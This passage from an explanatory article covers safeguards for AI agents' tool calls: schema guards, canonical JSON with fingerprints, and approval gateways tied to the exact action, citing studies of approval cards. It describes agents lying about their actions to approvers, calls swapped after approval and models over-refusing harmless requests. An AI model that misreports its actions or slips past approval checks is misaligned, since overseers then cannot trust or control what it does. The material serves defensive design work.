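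Guards and approvals are also among the main defences against overreach and planted instructions, but they check only the reading they are given. Developers should still limit an agent's powers first, since this helps with the more common failures. But anyone who builds a guard should make it read data the same way the executor does from the start. This takes much less work than preventing prompt injection, and it has a known solution.

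### Designs that leave one reading

Ana's developer could begin by rejecting ambiguous input. If the calendar's schema required dates in year-month-day order, `03/04/2027` would fail and the model would have to write `2027-04-03`. A strict parser likewise rejects repeated keys. The model might still choose the wrong month, but the choice would be visible to the guard, the executor and Ana.

The developer could also **close the schema to undeclared fields**. A schema normally accepts fields it doesn't declare. If a new version of the calendar let callers invite guests, an older guard might ignore the invitation field while the executor acted on it. With a closed schema, the guard would reject the call until someone updated the schema.

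Neither change helps with the missing calendar field. To handle that, one program should parse the call once, fill in the default values and give the result to both the guard and the executor. The guard would then find the shared calendar and ask Ana about it. This approach was the core of the only safeguard that stopped every attack in the tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz.

If the guard and the executor run on different computers, the result has to travel as text, and the receiver has to parse it again. **Canonical form** makes that safer. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, specify one for JSON. It forbids repeated keys, removes the spaces between tokens, sorts the keys at every level and writes each number and string in one fixed way. Lists keep their order. With the date corrected and the default filled in, Ana's call becomes:

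```json
{"arguments":{"calendar":"shared","nights":2,"note":"Room \"Gull\", breakfast included","start":"2027-04-03","title":"Harbour Guesthouse"},"name":"create_event"}
```

A program can compute a hash of this line, a short value that in practice changes whenever the text does. If the guard and the executor get the same hash, they have the same call.

The scheme can round very long numbers unless the sender writes them as strings. It treats an accented letter and the same letter followed by a separate accent as different, even though they look identical. It is a published specification but not an internet standard, and programs don't always follow it exactly. One approval toolkit from Microsoft writes decimals in Python's own way, so a checker written in another language could compute a different fingerprint. That error would block a valid action rather than let a wrong one through.

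Defaults are a bigger problem for agents. Rundgren and colleagues expect their scheme to avoid some of the trouble that XML signatures had, partly because JSON has no default values, but tool schemas add them back. If nobody fills in the calendar field before Ana's call is put into canonical form, the field will still be missing afterward. A program that misreads the original call will also write the wrong call in valid canonical form, much as Envoy AI Gateway put a misread value under a standard field name.

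Before the tool call, the mail connector could also **give the model verified fields** instead of the raw From line: the domain that passed DMARC, and the display name labelled as unverified. Chen, Paxson and Jiang proposed something similar for mail programs in 2020, but its value for assistants is an inference. For attachments, an extractor such as Prism similarly passes on what a person would see. After the call, the executor should **log what ran**, with the values it used and the fingerprint of the call that the guard approved. Ana's log would then show the shared calendar, regardless of what the model had written.

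| Design | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reject ambiguous input | Some usable data fails until the sender corrects it | Clear values that are wrong |
| Close schemas | Someone has to maintain a schema for every tool | Wrong values in declared fields |
| Parse once | Separate programs, often from different companies, must accept a shared result | Errors in the shared parser |
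| Canonical form | Long numbers need special treatment, and people find the text harder to read | Missing defaults and errors made before conversion |
| Verified fields | Mail providers and connectors have to pass on the results of their checks | Strangers with convincing domains of their own |
| Log what ran | The log holds more private data, and the executor has to be trustworthy | Harm already done |

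None of these designs would correct the outdated two-night stay in the guesthouse's plain-text email. Every program after the extractor would use the same wrong number of nights.

### Approving the exact action

Ana's approval can fail even if the guard and the executor agree, because she might be reading the agent's description instead of the call. Online payments have a similar problem. European rules require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be tied to the amount and payee shown to the payer, so that a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents:

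1. A gateway that the agent can't control receives the tool call and rejects any undeclared field.
2. It converts the call to the form in RFC 8785, stores it and computes its fingerprint.
3. It draws an approval card from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the fingerprint.
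5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent has since sent different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

Ana's card would list the date, the number of nights and the calendar, but it would name the shared calendar only if the gateway had filled in the default before drawing the card. Otherwise she would approve an exact copy of a call that didn't specify a calendar.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models from nine vendors, since some agents already send approval requests to a model. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the card. In one case, the agent described an email accurately except for a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

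The card also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of those refusals occurred because the test materials had placeholder text where an email's body should be. Excluding them lowers the rate to about 2%. The researchers designed both the card and the tests, and they tested only a small number of requests.

In place of human approvers, the researchers used programs that approved or refused actions according to fixed assumptions. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks got past a simulated approver that read the agent's description, compared with 3% for one that read the card. If the approver trusted the agent's text wherever it appeared, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation box. The language models did about equally well with and without the box.

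Tying the approval to the stored call was the more dependable half of the design. Attacks that changed the call after approval always worked when the approval didn't specify the action, but never worked against the gateway. The researchers also examined ten software packages for building agents, and could measure this protection in eight approval mechanisms. Three fully tied the approval to the action, one did so partly, and four could run something different from what the person had approved.

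The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but the experiments did not include tampering with that computer's display. The gateway took only a few milliseconds per call. The larger burden is on the user's attention, since harmless tasks needed 0.75 approvals on average. A simulated approver gave in to repeated requests 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on how many the agent could send.

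*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) shows how hard it can be to produce an accurate card for a shell command, whose effects are less obvious than a calendar entry's. Weng's prototype works out what a command would do and flags anything it can't interpret. It let 10.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of misuse pass without a warning, all of them through programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect.

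A shorter trusted list would let fewer harmful commands through but interrupt people even more often. The prototype compared fingerprints to detect commands swapped after approval, and it refused all three attempted swaps. However, Weng assumes that every action passes through the approval program and that the agent can't alter the approval screen, and the prototype enforces neither condition.

People may stop reading prompts that appear frequently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the value of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also suggests inserting requests with deliberate errors to see whether reviewers notice. The system blocks these requests before they can take effect.

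An exact approval can also go out of date. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that the same call can have a different effect if a default or the data behind it changes after approval. Suppose Ana agrees to use the shared calendar, and her company adds 20 people to it before the agent creates the event. The call and its fingerprint are the same, but 20 more people learn about her trip. The paper proposes a trial run that shows the user the effect before the real action. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes checking the approval record again immediately before an irreversible step and sending any failure back to a person. That check would catch the change only if the record included who could see the calendar.
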